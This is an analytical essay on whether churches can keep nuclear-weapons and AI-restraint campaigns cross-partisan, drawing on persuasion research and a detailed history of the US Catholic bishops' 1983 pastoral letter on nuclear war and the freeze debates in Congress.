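# Religious institutions as cross-partisan voices on nuclear weapons and AI

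## What does it mean for a cause to belong to a party, and how could a church prevent it?

A technology-restraint cause is a campaign to slow, limit or stop the development or deployment of a technology. One example is the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, whose supporters wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Another is the campaign to pause the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Religious leaders have entered both debates. The Catholic bishops of the United States condemned nuclear war in a 1983 letter, and in 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a papal letter of high teaching authority, to AI.

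Campaigns on nuclear weapons and AI usually need laws or treaties, and in the United States a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. A cause that only one party's voters favor will rarely win that much support, and whatever it wins may not survive the next election. Churches look like natural allies because their members vote for both parties. It is harder to say whether they can keep a cause from belonging to one party, partly because people mean several different things by "belonging."

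### Partisan coding

Partisan coding happens when the public comes to see a position or a speaker as belonging to one party. Either can be coded without the other. Republicans might come to see a pope as a Democrat and still agree with him about AI, or they might continue to like him but see his cause as a Democratic one.

The terms nonpartisan, bipartisan and cross-partisan are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. A speaker is nonpartisan if they endorse no party or candidate. A policy is bipartisan if politicians of both parties back it. A cause is cross-partisan if it draws substantial support from people of both parties, whatever the party leaderships say. A bishop who has never endorsed anyone can still plead for a measure that only Democratic voters want. A bill can have sponsors from both parties while most voters have never heard of it, and a cause can be popular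 with both parties' voters even if no Republican senator is willing to vote for it. A church can choose to be nonpartisan, but bipartisan and cross-partisan support depend on politicians and voters.

### Where people get their opinions

Most people don't have time to study missile inventories or the training of AI models, so they use source cues, meaning information about who holds a position, as a shortcut in deciding whether to accept it. The standard account is political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which traces how people turn what they hear from political elites and the media into preferences.

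His model has three steps: receive, accept, sample. People who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it. People resist messages that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, and a trusted politician's cue often alerts them to it. When a pollster calls, they sample whatever considerations come to mind and answer accordingly.

A church's warning about a technology therefore meets little partisan resistance if it comes before party leaders have taken sides, because listeners have no cue that their own side disagrees. After that, the partisans who follow politics most closely are likely to be the first to stop listening to the church.

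Among well-informed voters, opinions on unrelated issues are strongly correlated. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) shows this with a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Zaller concedes that shared values could also produce this pattern, but he thinks cue-taking explains it better.

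He also had second thoughts about how much elites control. Some opinions, such as fear of communism or hatred of taxes, are so strong that politicians usually accommodate them, and politicians often give cues that match what they expect the public to want. This makes it harder to credit a church, because if many people already dread a technology, both parties may adapt to that dread, and the cause will look cross-partisan whether or not a church supports it.

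Party cues may also be weaker than the theory suggests. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports a large survey experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. The researchers told some partisans that their own leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The messages persuaded them about as well as they persuaded partisans who weren't told this. So a church's case may still persuade people whose party leader opposes it if they hear it, though outside an experiment many may not.

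Identity-protective reasoning is a harder obstacle to overcome. It means accepting or rejecting a claim, or its source, according to whether it fits the views of one's group. Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* that it begins once a position becomes a "badge of membership". He thinks it can be rational, because one citizen's belief about global warming has no effect on the climate, but a citizen who disagrees with their group about it can lose friends.

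Kahan describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues asked members of the public whether certain highly credentialed scientists were experts on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Half the subjects read that the scientist thought the risk was high, and half that he thought it was low. Subjects tended to recognise the scientist as an expert when he agreed with the prevailing view in their own cultural group. The same thing could happen to a pope. Listeners who disagree with him might decide that he understands morality and theology but not missiles or software.

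Religion complicates this because many people want to please both their party and their church, and the two can take opposite positions. A person under this "cross-pressure" might side with the church or the party, or hesitate and say "don't know". Zaller's model does not predict which, because the response depends on whom the person trusts more on that subject and whether they have noticed the conflict.

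### Four ways to help, and how each can fail

A fair number of experiments have now tested religious persuasion, though few concern technology. *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) reanalyses the original data from 43 experiments using a single method. On a 100-point scale, religious messages moved opinion by about 1 point on average, and so did endorsements by religious leaders. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the effects varied widely. A Hindu message against sectarianism moved opinion by 11 points in India, and messages about forgiving former combatants moved it by 10 in Nigeria.

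A church can most obviously offer a trusted source to people who distrust campaigners. A Republican who assumes that disarmament activists are left-wing may still listen to his own pastor. Sarkar and Coppock distinguish two accounts of why this might work. Under the identity model, people move towards the position of a group they like and away from that of a group they dislike. Under the inference model, anyone, religious or not, may take a pastor's support as a sign that the policy is, say, moderate or decent. The difference matters for whether a cause comes to belong to a party, because if the identity model is right, an evangelical endorsement could win over Republicans while putting off secular Democrats. Across eight tests of religious endorsements, the effects ranged from minus 4 to plus 7 points, and none of the designs could distinguish the two models.

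This route fails when the public comes to see the speaker as partisan. A quarrel between a pope and a president would be enough to begin that shift. The president's supporters would then have a reason to see the pope as an opponent, and his words would lose their special value with the audience that campaigners could not reach by themselves.

A church can also use moral language that doesn't belong to a party. "Regulation" and "arms control" sound partisan in a way that "human dignity" and "the killing of innocents" may not. *When authorities collide*, a paper on human rights campaigns, similarly argues that religious leaders can use the same moral vocabulary that political leaders claim for themselves. Another experiment Kahan describes gives some reason to think that framing can matter this much. People with strong pro-market views rated the evidence for global warming more highly after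 reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that would spare business from emission limits, because accepting the evidence no longer meant siding with regulators.

People can hear a moral message selectively. If a text upholds both a nation's right to defend itself and strict limits on its weapons, hawks can quote one paragraph and doves another, and both may feel that it confirms their views. The religious wording may also add little. Sarkar and Coppock compared religious messages with secular ones of similar content in 14 tests, and the religious versions did better by 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

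**Cross-pressure on believers** is the mechanism that bears most directly on the gap between the parties. If a church opposes a technology that Republican leaders favour, its Republican members face a conflict between church and party that its Democratic members do not, so support for the church's position should rise mainly among Republicans. This requires believers to respond more strongly than other people, which they did not do in the experiments. The average effect was about 1 point for both adherents and everyone else, and it was much the same for more and less devout people.

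Believers can escape the conflict because churches speak about abortion, immigration, marriage and poverty as well as technology, and a listener may judge these positions together. A Republican annoyed by the bishops on immigration can discount them on AI, and a Democrat can do the same because of abortion. Catholic teaching also lets Catholics disagree about prudential judgments, which apply a moral principle to a particular policy, so a Catholic can reject a nuclear freeze or an AI pause without feeling disloyal to the Church.

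Finally, **congregations can spread the message**. They meet every week and hear from someone they know. Sarkar and Coppock cite the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse's point that religious communication also shows members what others in their group know and how they understand an issue. A Republican who hears a sermon against autonomous weapons also gets a cue from seeing his Republican neighbours nod.

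But the clergy have to pass the message on. A pastor with a politically divided congregation has good reasons to preach about something else, and a priest may disagree with his bishop. Survey experiments don't measure how often clergy fail to pass the message on, because the researchers deliver it themselves. They also don't measure what years of repetition might do. Sarkar and Coppock found that messages resembling real religious communication moved opinion 3.4 points more than artificial ones, but they have little confidence in the comparison because they classified the messages after seeing the results.

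### What would count as success?

The averages from these experiments cover all participants together, so they don't show whether Democrats and Republicans moved closer. To see why that matters, suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a pause on some technology. The partisan gap, which is the difference between the two parties' support on the same survey question, is 30 percentage points. A church then speaks out, and the table shows three possible outcomes a year later. The last column assumes that the parties are equal in size and leaves out independents.

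| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| More support, same gap | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 65% |
| Narrower gap | 72% | 55% | 17 points | 63.5% |
| Wider gap | 80% | 38% | 42 points | 59% |

A campaigner who only wants the most supporters should prefer 80/50. That result also makes the cause more cross-partisan, in the sense that half of Republicans now back it, but it leaves the partisan gap unchanged. The 72/55 result wins slightly fewer people overall, but it counts as success against partisan coding because it narrows the gap, and it gives a Republican senator a majority of Republican voters to point to. At 80/38, the campaign could truthfully announce that overall support has grown by 4 points, even though it has failed by the standard of keeping the cause out of party politics.

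A narrower gap doesn't always mean more support for the cause, though. If support moved to 60 percent among Democrats and 50 percent among Republicans, the gap would shrink to 10 points, but overall support would stay the same because the gains among Republicans would only offset the losses among Democrats.

Prevention is even harder to see in a poll. If the numbers were 70/40 and party leaders were about to push them to 75/25, a church that held them at 70/40 would have achieved a great deal, but a before-and-after survey would show no change. These figures also don't measure the speaker's own party image. Pollsters need separate questions for that, such as those used to calculate net favourability, which is the percentage who view a person favourably minus the percentage who view them unfavourably. A pope's net favourability among Republicans could collapse while support for the cause stays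 at 72/55.

### Who speaks for whom

What a religious statement can achieve also depends on who makes it. The Catholic Church has the clearest chain of authority. The pope heads it, and its central government, the Holy See, "acts and speaks for the whole Roman Catholic Church", according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). The Holy See also has full diplomatic relations with 184 states, by the count in the Australian foreign ministry's *The Holy See country brief*.

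A national bishops' conference, the standing assembly of a country's bishops, has limited power to speak for them, and each bishop keeps authority over his own diocese. Under canon 455 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, a conference cannot act in the name of all its bishops unless all of them consent, except in a few areas assigned to it by Church law or Rome. In 1998, fifteen years after the American bishops' letter on nuclear war, John Paul II's *Apostolos Suos* tightened the rules on teaching. A conference's doctrinal declaration now counts as authoritative teaching only if the bishops approve it unanimously, or if two-thirds approve it and Rome confirms it. A committee of bishops cannot issue such teaching.

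Evangelicals, Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, have nothing comparable. The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest conservative evangelical denomination in the country, according to ABC News's *Southern Baptists vote to advance a formal ban* (2026), but it does not govern its churches. Its *SBC Governance* describes each congregation as autonomous. Churches send representatives, called messengers, to an annual meeting that votes on nonbinding resolutions, and an Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission represents Southern Baptists on moral and cultural issues. *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings*, from the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions, calls a resolution "a snapshot in time" that expresses only the views of the messengers who were in the room.

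The National Association of Evangelicals is a voluntary alliance founded in 1942. It represents 40 denominations, according to its *About Us* page, and lobbies the administration and Congress on their behalf. The Southern Baptist Convention is not a member. In 1990 the association's head estimated that 30 million evangelicals belonged to no national evangelical body, as Christianity Today's *NAE* (1990) reported. The association's member churches then had 4.1 million communicants.

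No office can speak for all evangelicals. Authority rests with congregations, denominations and popular preachers, and a pastor who dislikes a national statement can ignore it without breaking any rule. A campaign to restrain a technology therefore cannot win over evangelicals as a bloc with a single endorsement, but a politician who wants to discredit its message has no evangelical equivalent of the pope to attack.

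## What did the US Catholic bishops say about nuclear weapons in 1983?

On May 3, 1983, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, now the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on war and peace. A pastoral letter is a formal teaching document from bishops to the Catholics in their care. The bishops ruled out attacks on civilians, rejected any first use of nuclear weapons and doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. They accepted nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, but only on strict conditions. They worked on the letter for two and a half years, and in the final year the Reagan administration tried to change their minds.

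### How the bishops wrote it

At the bishops' general meeting in November 1980, several of them raised the subject of war. The conference's president, Archbishop John Roach, then appointed a committee of five bishops led by Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop of Cincinnati. Bernardin moved to Chicago and became a cardinal before the committee finished.

Two members came from opposite sides of the debate. Thomas Gumbleton, an auxiliary bishop in Detroit, had led Pax Christi USA, the American branch of a Catholic peace movement. John O'Connor was a bishop for the armed forces and, according to The Catholic Register, had served as a Navy chaplain from 1952 to 1979, including four years as chief of Navy chaplains. Hawks could easily have dismissed a letter from Gumbleton alone as pacifism, but O'Connor's name gave Catholics who trusted the military a reason to read it.

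The committee met 14 times between July 1981 and July 1982. Its witness list is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)* (2021), a folder of Reagan White House papers. The bishops heard two former secretaries of defense, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American team in the first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union. They also heard moral theologians, retired officers, and Molly Rush, one of eight protesters who had hammered on missile nose cones in a Pennsylvania factory. Four serving officials also appeared: Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department, the arms negotiator Edward Rowny, and Eugene Rostow, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

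A memo in the folder records Rostow's session with the committee on May 13, 1982. He told the bishops that American nuclear weapons had kept the peace since the Second World War, and that the Soviets would give up their advantage only if the alternative looked worse. Bernardin asked why the administration still opposed SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States had signed in 1979 but never ratified. Bishop George Fulcher of Columbus asked how serious the Soviets would be in the meantime if meaningful negotiations had to wait years for the United States to catch up. Rostow replied that the United States wanted equal deterrent power and was therefore justified in asking the Soviets to give up more.

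In June 1982, the committee sent its first draft to the American bishops, the Vatican and some foreign bishops' conferences. In it, the committee called deterrence "objectively a sinful situation", which Catholics could tolerate as the lesser of two evils while negotiations went on. The committee also warned that if the hope of disarmament disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them.

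Officials in Washington read the draft closely. One of them wrote an unsigned critique, in the same folder, that listed the draft's positive and negative elements. The positive elements included the rejection of unilateral disarmament and a "grudging acceptance" of deterrence. The negative elements included support for a freeze and such strict limits on using nuclear weapons that the Soviets might stop believing the threat.

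The White House's National Security Council became involved when Clare Boothe Luce, a former ambassador and well-known Catholic Republican, asked for comments on the draft. In July 1982 its staff wrote a reply for William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, to sign. The reply is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, in a folder titled *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*. "Active measures" were covert Soviet influence operations. The staff complained that the bishops had ignored Reagan's arms control proposals and misunderstood American targeting. They wrote that the bishops' position was otherwise "remarkably consistent with current U.S. policy, with one notable exception", the first use of nuclear weapons.

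Catholics in the administration also argued with the bishops publicly and in religious terms. Rowny wrote that his conscience as a Catholic and his reading of Church teaching had convinced him that deterrence was the only moral course. Matthew Murphy, an information officer at the arms control agency, debated Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle on whether Christ's example of turning the other cheek called for unilateral disarmament.

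The whole conference debated a second draft in November 1982. In Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb*, Bernardin summed it up as a warning that the arms race was increasing the danger of nuclear war and that its costs were intolerable. During the meeting, a seven-page letter arrived from Clark, who thought the committee was still getting American policy wrong. Christianity Today's *Bishops Debate Bomb* reported that Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to replace the draft with statements by Pope John Paul II. He thought the committee had ignored the suffering of people under communism, and he feared that the letter would involve the bishops in the presidential campaign. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York warned that the issue could seriously divide the Church and the country, according to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*.

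On January 18 and 19, 1983, the Americans met representatives of European bishops' conferences at the Vatican. The Europeans were especially interested in what the letter would say about first use, because NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to defend their countries against a Soviet invasion. The Americans later called the consultation "very helpful" but gave no account of it in the letter. Time's *Roman Catholic leaders again criticize U.S. nuclear arms policy* reported a confidential memo in which Bernardin told the other bishops that in February he had discussed the letter's contents with John Paul II.

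The third draft went out after Easter. Time thought it met some of the criticisms from American conservatives and from Catholics abroad but was still a sweeping critique of American strategy. Crisis Magazine's *The Bishops Pastoral Beginning Not End* judged that it differed from the first two drafts in substance as well as style. The section on deterrence supports that judgment. The June 1982 draft described a "sinful situation" that Catholics could tolerate, while the final text said they could accept deterrence on conditions and dropped from that section the warning that the Church might have to condemn possession of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say who brought about the change, because the administration and those who followed John Paul II both wanted a milder judgment. The pope had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable.

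The dispute that attracted attention at the end was over the committee's third draft, which proposed to "curb" new nuclear weapons rather than "halt" them, as the committee had earlier wanted. "Halt" was much closer to the position of the freeze campaign. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, had introduced a resolution calling for a mutual and verifiable freeze. A government could not claim to be halting the arms race if it was building new missiles while negotiating about old ones, but it could still claim to be curbing it.

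At their final meeting, in Chicago, the bishops restored the word "halt". This dispelled the idea that they had given in to the administration, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, although Reagan's officials won two other revisions, one of which explicitly recognised the administration's interest in arms control. The bishops wanted the superpowers to agree at once to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons, which was in effect a freeze, though they didn't call it one. They explained in a footnote that they chose their own language because they didn't want to be identified with "one specific political initiative", or to have their words used against one.

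On May 3, the third day of debate, the bishops approved the letter by 238 votes to 9 (Fahey, 2022, *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution*), more than the two-thirds majority they needed.

### From just war to deterrence

The bishops began with the just-war tradition, under which war is presumed wrong unless it meets certain conditions. A government needs a just cause and the legal authority to declare war. It must aim at peace, try every peaceful alternative first and have a reasonable chance of success. The good it expects must outweigh the harm, and it may not treat its own side as absolutely right. Once the fighting starts, it must also follow the rules of discrimination, which forbids direct attacks on non-combatants, and proportionality, which forbids even unintended harm that is excessive for what an attack can achieve.

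The bishops wrote that individual Catholics could be pacifists, but that governments had a right and a duty to defend their people. Their conference had already used just-war criteria to reach a conclusion the US government disliked. In 1971 it decided that the devastation in Vietnam and the damage to American society meant the United States could no longer justify the war.

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops rejected **attacks on civilians** without exception, even in retaliation after an enemy had destroyed American cities, and told Christians to refuse orders to kill non-combatants deliberately. The administration said it agreed. In a letter of January 15, 1983, Clark told Bernardin that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such", only the armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war.

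The bishops accepted that the government's promise not to target civilians answered one moral question, at least in principle. But the American war plan reportedly listed 60 military targets in Moscow and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials admitted to the bishops' committee that in a large exchange, the deaths from attacks on military targets would be almost indistinguishable from those of a deliberate attack on cities. The bishops therefore also considered proportionality, by which a war plan could be immoral even if it didn't target civilians. They thought it perverse to justify a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million people because they happened to live near a military target.

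The bishops disagreed most directly with the government about **first use**. If the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe and NATO was losing, NATO would probably use nuclear weapons before the Soviets did. The bishops could not think of any situation that would justify this, no matter how small the scale. Expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle would probably lose control, fire more and more weapons, and expand their targets beyond military ones. Harold Brown had written while secretary of defense that the odds of such escalation were high.

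The staff who drafted Clark's reply to Luce also feared that any war between the superpowers could get out of hand, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that the main task was to prevent a war, and that the Soviets would be more tempted to invade if they could rule out a nuclear response. A pledge of no first use should reduce the chance that a conventional war in Europe turns nuclear, but it might increase the chance of a conventional war. If it halved the first probability and doubled the second, the overall risk of nuclear war would stay the same. Settling the disagreement required knowing which effect would be larger, and nobody had the evidence to show that.

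The bishops wanted NATO to move rapidly to a policy of no first use, but only as it built up an adequate non-nuclear defence, which they accepted would take time and might cost more. Starting a nuclear war would cross a barrier that had held since 1945, and the bishops thought this carried a moral responsibility of its own, apart from any question of probabilities.

The bishops did not outright forbid **limited nuclear war**, in which a country that has suffered a nuclear attack fires back at military targets only. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, could make precise decisions under stress, and could rely on their computers. They also asked whether the dead would still number in the millions, and how anyone could limit the radiation and famine that followed. A just war needs a reasonable hope of success, and they doubted that there could be such a hope after a nuclear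 exchange. They wrote that the burden of proof lay with people who believed that a nuclear war could be meaningfully limited. On the same grounds, they opposed talk of "winnable" or "protracted" nuclear war, and any strategy that went beyond deterring an attack to planning for a long series of strikes and counterstrikes.

**Deterrence** was the hardest problem, because it depends on threatening to do something the bishops thought was almost certainly wrong. "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" they asked. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, Archbishop Peter Gerety of Newark had already told a Senate committee in 1976 that possessing the weapons as a deterrent might be the lesser of two evils, but only temporarily and alongside extraordinary efforts to negotiate. In a June 1982 message, John Paul II was slightly more favourable.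 He judged deterrence acceptable "in current conditions", as a step towards disarmament and not as an end in itself.

The bishops followed him and gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". (Later popes took a harder line.) Their reason was that governments had to prevent nuclear war and also protect the freedom and independence of nations, and a balance of forces could serve both purposes for a time. They attached three conditions:

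- Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which rules out plans to "prevail" in a nuclear war.
- A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack but may not seek superiority.
- Governments must judge each new weapon or change of strategy by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

These conditions conflicted with parts of Reagan's programme. The bishops opposed weapons that could destroy the other side's protected missiles but were easy to destroy, because such weapons are useful mainly in a first strike and could tempt either side to fire early in a crisis. They named no such weapons in the main text, but noted in a footnote that several experts would include the MX and Pershing II missiles, which the administration wanted to deploy. They also asked for a complete ban on nuclear tests and the removal of short-range nuclear weapons from places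 that an invader could quickly overrun. They welcomed the idea of deep cuts in both arsenals but were guarded in praising the administration's proposals, which they described as "said to be designed" to achieve such cuts.

The bishops had narrow grounds for accepting deterrence. They held that a government may not even intend to kill innocent people as part of a deterrent strategy. If they had also condemned every possible retaliation against military targets, the United States would have had no use for its weapons that it could rightly intend, and the deterrent would have been hard to accept. Their doubts about limited war brought them close to condemning all such retaliation, but they did not do so.

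Some bishops wanted to reject deterrence. They argued that it had not led to substantial disarmament, and that governments might use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons. The majority called this a legitimate concern and included it in the letter, but their only answer was the conditions, which depended on people continuing to apply them. A president could quote the word "acceptance", and the bishops would then have to remind the public of the conditions.

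### Which statements bind Catholics

A letter this specific could have forced many Catholics to choose between their bishops and their government. The bishops tried to avoid this by ranking their statements by authority. Universal moral principles, such as the immunity of non-combatants, have the highest authority and bind everyone. Elsewhere the bishops repeated the teaching of recent popes and of the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. Their prudential judgments on particular weapons and policies have less authority, because they rest on facts that may change or that people of good will may interpret differently. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops described these judgments as "not binding in conscience" but asked Catholics to consider them seriously.

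The idea was already in the first draft, where the committee wrote that religious groups should not claim that theirs were the only opinions people of good will could hold. The bishops made it much more prominent in the final version, explaining it in the summary and again at the start of the main text. They used the policy of no first use as their example of a prudential judgment. The table sets out that argument step by step.

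| Step in the argument | Kind of statement | May a Catholic disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use force that does more harm than its purpose can justify | Universal moral principle | No |
| A first use of nuclear weapons would probably escalate out of control | Judgment of fact, from expert testimony | Yes |
| First use is therefore wrong, and NATO should move towards renouncing it | Prudential judgment | Yes, after serious consideration |

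A Catholic in the Pentagon could accept the principle, believe that the threat of first use was preventing a Soviet invasion, and still support NATO's strategy in good conscience. They could not in good conscience support a plan to destroy Soviet cities in revenge, because the ban on killing civilians is one of the binding principles.

The ranking is easy to miss because the bishops' tone did not always match it. They called a nuclear response to a conventional attack "morally unjustifiable", which sounds as final as anything they wrote about killing civilians. Only the introduction and a footnote told readers that Catholics could disagree with this judgment. The bishops seem to have expected misunderstandings, since they asked people not to quote short passages out of context.

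Disclaimers of this kind didn't satisfy everyone in the government. In June 1982 Archbishop James Hickey of Washington mentioned in his own pastoral letter that he supported a freeze, but said he did not wish to use the letter to urge others to join him. An official at the arms control agency still accused him, in a memo held at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, of putting "subtle but firm pressure" on Catholics under his authority. The official had a point, because some Catholics will treat their archbishop's stated position as guidance, whatever he says about its status.

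The ranking also hurt the bishops' cause. They spoke with most authority on a principle the government already claimed to follow, that nobody may target civilians, and with least authority on the policies it rejected, such as no first use and a halt to new weapons. This made it easier to keep the letter nonpartisan, but it also spared Catholic Republicans much of the conflict between church and party that might have moved them towards the bishops' position.

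## Was the bishops' letter treated as a party document?

Conservative Catholics accused the bishops of writing their letter to help the Democrats. Little more than a year later, during the 1984 presidential campaign, liberals complained that bishops were interfering in politics. By then the nuclear freeze had become official Democratic policy.

### The freeze in Congress

On May 4, 1983, the day after the bishops approved their letter, the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a mutual and verifiable nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149. About five in six of the Democrats who voted supported it (218 to 43), as did just over a third of the Republicans (60 to 106).

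The bishops' letter probably made no difference to the result of the House's 1983 freeze vote. Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* records that in August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a Republican text on arms reductions. The Democrats then gained 26 seats in the November elections. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, the "mainly Republican opponents" of the 1983 resolution had delayed its approval, which was certain, for nearly two months. On April 21, before the bishops met in Chicago, House Speaker Thomas "Tip" O'Neill predicted a victory by 50 to 100 votes.

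The parties had also taken sides by then. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reported that seven Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a freeze in 1982. Only four did in March 1983, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*, although the committee's membership had changed. An April 21 vote to cut the debate short was much more partisan, with 214 Democrats and no Republicans in favour and 34 Democrats and 160 Republicans against, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). O'Neill insisted afterwards that "This is not a Democratic issue". His opponents said the Democrats were turning the resolution into a vote of no confidence in Reagan's arms policy. Members usually follow their party on procedure, so this vote exaggerates the disagreement about the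 freeze itself, but it would still have given newspaper readers a clear cue that the freeze was a Democratic cause.

Voters were less divided than Congress. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that about 30% of American voters could vote on freeze referendums in 1982, and that New Jersey's passed in every county. The bishops were therefore addressing a cause that was popular across party lines but already associated with one party in Washington.

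The resolution was also weak enough for a wavering Republican to support. It was nonbinding and let the United States keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. Just before the final vote, the House voted 221 to 203 to add an amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, under which a freeze would lapse if reductions didn't follow within a period set by the negotiators. There weren't enough Republicans to reach 221, so more than 50 Democrats must have voted for it, and both sides claimed victory.

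Reagan, who in March had asked evangelicals to oppose the freeze, called the resolution "not an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983). He singled out the Levitas amendment for praise and didn't mention the bishops. He had little reason to attack them, since millions of Catholics had voted for him in 1980 and he could oppose the freeze without telling them that their bishops were wrong.

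Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, led the fight against the resolution in the House. He was a Catholic and one of the bishops' most important allies against abortion. According to Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, he entertained the House by comparing the sponsors' position on whether the freeze was binding to "a carnivorous vegetarian or a reflective Democrat". All the other Illinois Republicans also voted against the resolution, and all but one of the state's Democrats voted for it. Hyde is only one man, but his ties to the bishops might have moved him towards their position, and they don't seem to have done so.

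The Republican-led Senate never passed a freeze. On October 31, 1983, it voted 58 to 40 to kill a proposal by Edward Kennedy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate rejects nuclear freeze* (1983) called the vote "a major victory for President Reagan". The Senate had 55 Republicans, so at least three Democrats voted to kill the proposal. Kennedy tried again in October 1984 and lost 55 to 42.

### The 1984 platforms

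Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, promised in a campaign brochure to "work out a mutual and verifiable freeze" with the Soviets, as Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary* shows. Reagan favoured a rival plan, the "build-down", under which each side would remove two warheads for every new one it deployed. Mondale opposed it because, according to Time, he thought it was at odds with a freeze. People who wanted to restrain nuclear weapons now had to choose between a Democratic plan and a Republican one.

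In the platform it adopted that summer, the Democratic Party promised temporary moratoria on testing and deploying several kinds of weapon, leading to a comprehensive freeze. Jesse Jackson's campaign wanted the party to rule out first use altogether, according to The Harvard Crimson. The party instead proposed to strengthen NATO's conventional forces so that the alliance could move towards no first use, which is very close to what the bishops had written. But the platform's arms control section doesn't mention the bishops, and it refers to religious leaders only in a list of groups whose support a Democratic president would seek.

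The table compares the bishops' positions with those of the two parties. The Democratic position on abortion comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *Highlights of the Democratic draft platform* (1984), and the last column comes from the Republican Party platform.

| Issue | Catholic bishops | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear weapons | Immediate, verifiable halt by both superpowers | Mutual, verifiable freeze | Reductions "rather than merely freezing" |
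| Purpose of the arsenal | Only to deter; no plans to prevail in a nuclear war | "To deter war, not to fight it" | To deter war, but the US must "clearly prevail" in any conflict |
| MX missile | Named in a footnote as a weapon that experts consider destabilising | End production | Modernise nuclear forces |
| Abortion | Legal protection for the unborn | Support the right to abortion | Constitutional amendment to protect the unborn |

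A Catholic who read only the first three rows could reasonably conclude that the bishops were Democrats. The last row points the other way, and the bishops gave it far more attention in 1984.

### The conservative Catholic case

The most substantial reply to the bishops came from Michael Novak, a Catholic philosopher at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Novak had written speeches for the Democratic ticket in 1972 and later represented Reagan's administration at the UN Commission on Human Rights. In 1983 he published *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, first as a long magazine essay and then as a book.

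Novak started from a government's duty to protect innocent people. If the United States gave up its deterrent, it would expose its own people and its allies to Soviet attack or blackmail, so disarming would not free it from moral blame. The bishops had asked whether a nation may threaten what it may never do. Novak answered that people who maintain a deterrent do intend to use the weapons, but only in the sense that they keep them ready so that nobody ever will. A government that had privately decided never to fire its weapons would be bluffing, and would find it hard to keep up the training and planning that make a deterrent credible.

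Novak's argument is a good one against giving up deterrence, but the bishops hadn't asked the United States to do that. They held that a government may not intend to kill civilians, even conditionally. The good overall purpose Novak saw in deterrence doesn't remove that problem, because the officers who maintain the system must still be ready to carry out an order to kill civilians if deterrence fails. The dispute didn't depend on party. Many Democrats supported NATO's strategy and could have agreed with Novak.

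Novak also thought decisions about arms belonged mainly to laypeople with the relevant knowledge and responsibility. The bishops had partly conceded this by letting Catholics disagree with their policy judgments.

Phyllis Schlafly, a Catholic activist who had led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment (a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women), argued that the letter was a political document whose real purpose was to attack the Reagan administration. She said it would lend respectability to Democrats like Mondale who supported both the freeze and abortion rights. As evidence, she noted that the second draft came out shortly before the referendums of November 1982 and the final letter in time for the vote in Congress.

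The letter's timing doesn't show much about whether it was partisan. The bishops took up the subject in November 1980, before Reagan took office and well before Congress had a freeze resolution to vote on. The final letter and the House vote fell in the same week largely because Republicans had delayed the vote for nearly two months. The resolution's sponsors had wanted the vote in March, before the final letter came out.

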